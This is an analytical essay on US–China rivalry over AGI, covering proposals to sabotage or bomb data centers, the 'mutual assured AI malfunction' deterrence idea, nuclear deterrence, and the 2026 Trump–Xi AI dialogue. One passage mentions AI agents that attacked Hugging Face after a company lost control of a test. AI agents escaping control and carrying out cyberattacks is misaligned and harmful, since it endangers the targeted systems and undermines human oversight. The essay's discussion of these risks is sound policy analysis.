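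Newspapers and websites focused on the most violent option. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes discusses sabotaging the leading country's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes bombing and missile strikes as the final option and the one most likely to cause escalation.

CNAS's recommendations are milder than the headline. It wants the American government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and create diplomatic channels to discuss AGI with China. In its summary, CNAS warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict or disaster, and that officials will have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of choosing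 one.

An exercise isn't a decision to attack, and it might persuade officials that an attack would be a mistake. But the other side hears about such plans too. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. It suggested that the report's ideas could become official policy because people move between CNAS and the government, and warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat.

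We can't infer what China's leaders plan to do from an angry newspaper article, or American policy from a think tank's report. But a Chinese official who takes the possibility of strikes seriously has good reason to hide and disperse data centers. American officials would then know less about Chinese AI, which could make them more afraid of it.

The same reasoning applies in reverse. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers in self-defense. If AGI would decide the balance of power, China has more reason to consider a preventive attack today, because the United States has the stronger models. Data centers are already military targets; Iran hit some of Amazon's with missiles during its war with the United States.

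### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope the same threat could prevent a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which any country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without being destroyed in return.

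*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the central passage on why countries would fear a rival's superintelligence. Everyone's survival is at risk if the rival loses control of it, and even if the rival keeps control, other countries' survival depends on what the rival chooses to do. They would therefore act before the rival finished building it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the forecast that they would launch cyberattacks on data centers, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing.

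If MAIM worked, it would solve the commitment problem. A rising country can't make a binding promise to show restraint, but its rival wouldn't need one if it could always stop the country's AI project later. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose ways to keep the arrangement stable, such as making clear in advance how each side would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

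MAIM depends on countries detecting a dangerous project in time, because they have to act before the harm occurs. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can wait until missiles have been launched, since it will still be able to retaliate. Satellites can photograph a data center and help estimate its electricity use, but they can't show what its chips are computing. Mueller expects outsiders to find it difficult to anticipate or follow progress toward AGI precisely.

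Countries would also need to agree on a red line. A limit on computing power seems the easiest to measure, but it would soon become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make the same computing power 2.8 times as effective each year, which would make it about 22 times as effective after three years. By then, developers could stay within the limit and still produce AI whose training would have far exceeded it when the countries set it. A vague red line might avoid this problem, but the two sides could understand it differently.

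Even a clear line can fail as a deterrent. Mueller notes that a rival can safely go up to a precise line, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats in the past decade. If the sabotage is subtle, the victim may not know who did it.

Dispersed computing also makes sabotage difficult. If a country trains its AI in 20 equally large data centers, and an attack on each has a 90 percent chance of working, the attacker disables 18 on average. With a tenth of its computing power left, the country would need five years for a training run that should have taken six months. But if it had already finished training, it could keep copies of the model elsewhere and run it in the two surviving data centers. Sabotage therefore does much more damage before the model is trained, so a government that relies on it can't wait for proof that the model is dangerous.

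The threat of equal retaliation may not discourage sabotage either. Mueller writes that a country losing the race might gladly accept such a trade, because if each side destroyed the other's best data centers, the leader would lose more.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI facilities built far from cities so that sabotage remains possible without killing large numbers of people. Mueller also describes the opposite approach, in which facilities are placed near civilians. This makes an attack look more likely to escalate, which can discourage a rival from attacking.

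In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, instead of pursuing an all-out race. They draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines helped stabilize the nuclear rivalry by making a surprise attack less attractive.

Resilience weakens MAIM because it makes sabotage less effective. If the United States protected its data centers and kept racing, China would lose its least drastic way of stopping it. Chinese leaders who believed that an American AGI would end their independence would have to choose between accepting that loss and starting a larger war. Resilience is therefore much safer if the United States also slows down, or if China doesn't believe that finishing second would be fatal.

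### Whether AGI would undo nuclear deterrence

In his chapter for the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that fear of falling behind in AI wouldn't start a war. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but no country can safely invade it because it might use its nuclear weapons. Enormous economic growth from AGI wouldn't change that. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match that the stronger side tends to win, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

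To escape this, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defense. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and AGI gives the attacker a 99 percent chance of sinking each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is about 90 percent, which leaves roughly a one in ten chance that at least one submarine survives with enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker would also have to find mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons, and could not rehearse the operation realistically.

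The attempts might not be independent, because a single breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at sea. But the rival could respond by moving some of its submarines to a large lake. Fearon passes on a suggestion that enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Even if missile defense became perfect, a country could smuggle warheads into its rival's territory or deliver them by underwater drone.

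*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure even if China pursues dominance in AI. A commentary from LawAI argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, but if AGI threatens deterrence, countries will take desperate risks to preserve it, endangering everyone no matter who wins.

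This is a strong reason to doubt that AGI would bring complete military dominance. A crisis is still possible, because leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. He accepts that small improvements in first-strike capability would push rivals to take countermeasures, some of them dangerous. He also accepts that mutual fear in an intense crisis could make a first strike more tempting.

Nuclear deterrence also protects data centers less well than it protects capitals. Mueller thinks some attacks must be too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though even the country under attack may not know beforehand which ones. If a leader considers nuclear war 50 times as bad as falling behind in AI, and sabotage is sure to succeed, it will look worthwhile to that leader as long as the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 2 percent. For the billions of people who would suffer in such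 a war, a chance near 2 percent would be a terrible risk to take to sabotage a data center.

### How quickly power could shift

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Fearon and Mueller expect a delay between inventing advanced AI and using it effectively. Mueller assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armies.

Slow adoption helps less than it might seem to. Suppose that a victory now would settle the next 20 years, and that war costs *c* in each of them. If the country's chance of winning falls by *d* over the next year, attacking now pays when

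19*d* > (1 − *p*₁) + *c*.

The table uses the same invented fall as before, from 80 to 30 percent, at a steady rate.

| Time the whole fall takes | Attack pays if the yearly cost is below |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.75 |
| 20 years | 0.28 |
| 40 years | 0.04 |

Even if the shift takes a decade, the country would still be very tempted to prevent it, because it would live with the consequences for the rest of the 20 years. Delay alone removes the temptation only if the shift takes longer than the benefits of victory would last. The better reason for optimism is that the weakening country can use the time to catch up. If it does, its chance of winning never falls to 30 percent.

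China seems close enough to the United States in AI that an American monopoly on AGI would be short. Epoch AI has estimated that, since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. If China built AGI seven months after the United States, the monopoly would end well before most of the US military had adopted the technology. A government that expects to catch up so soon has much less reason to start a war.

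The size of this gap is uncertain, however, because it is measured between models that outsiders can test, and companies use stronger ones internally first. The lead could also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. If research went twice as fast, seven months would bring as much progress as 14 months did before. And if two countries have equally good models but one has five times as many chips, that country is more powerful because it can run five times as many copies.

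A small gap may reassure the country that is behind but worry the one that is ahead. If American leaders think AGI will decide the balance of power, a seven-month lead over China will look fragile to them, and each new Chinese model will give them a reason to hurry or consider sabotage.

### Whether China would want to stop an American AGI

Chinese leaders might not want to launch a preventive attack. Mueller suggests that they could be content to let the United States build AGI first, then copy the technology and use it more effectively. Attacking American laboratories would destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI built by a private company.

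Chinese policy gives this some support. A commentary published with *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* says most experts think China isn't pursuing AGI. It cites a 2025 government plan that targets 70 percent AI adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. CNAS is more cautious, finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although the Chinese AI community isn't organized around it the way Silicon Valley is, and may never be.

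A country that mostly wants to adopt AI can still become frightened of falling behind. Chinese leaders may not mind being seven months behind as long as they can buy chips, study published research and copy what works. They might feel differently if the United States cut them off from all of that and announced that it would soon have a decisive weapon.

### What the two governments have agreed

On September 25, 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also promised a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

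*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The difference is mostly a matter of taste, but negotiators of a future agreement to limit "superintelligence" would need to specify whether it covered chatbots.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

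Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. The main result, according to Bessent, was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also told CNBC that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is one American official's description of a conversation. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi more generally, saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

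Press accounts of the summit don't mention a separate session of the dialogue, though officials may have met privately. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* said that day that the two sides still had to work out the details of the incident channel. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

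An incident channel could be useful even if the governments agree on nothing else. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have thought it was an American operation. The White House could have called to explain that a company had lost control of a test, but those officials might not have believed it, since a government caught spying would say the same thing. An established channel and some shared technical knowledge would have made the explanation easier to check.

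None of this solves Fearon's commitment problem, because a phone call can correct a false belief about what a rival is doing but can't stop the rival from using its advantage later. Better information might even make an attack more likely, if it convinced a government that its rival was about to pull ahead.

To solve the problem, the countries would need some way to make restraint last. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage proposes that governments agree on safety and security standards, have auditors check them, and punish violations with measures such as tariffs and trade embargoes. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten military action. He thinks this differs from a preventive strike because every country would know the standards beforehand. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" that would make military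 AI recognizable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. That could make inspections less intrusive, but it wouldn't do much about a civilian AGI that a country could later give to its army.

Unofficial talks are further along in some ways. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says Chinese and American experts have quietly continued to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks over the past few years. These experts can prepare the technical part of an agreement, such as what an inspector would need to see, but they can't commit their governments to it.

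Rediff reports that the United States will restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such restrictions could preserve an American lead without force, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that their country is being held back permanently. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's main supply of oil to make it stop its conquests in Asia. Japanese planners expected the navy to run out of fuel within about two years, and Japan attacked in December while it still could. The comparison is far from exact, because China can make its own chips, though not yet the best ones, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But it suggests that slowing a rival peacefully is safer if the rival can also expect a tolerable future without fighting.
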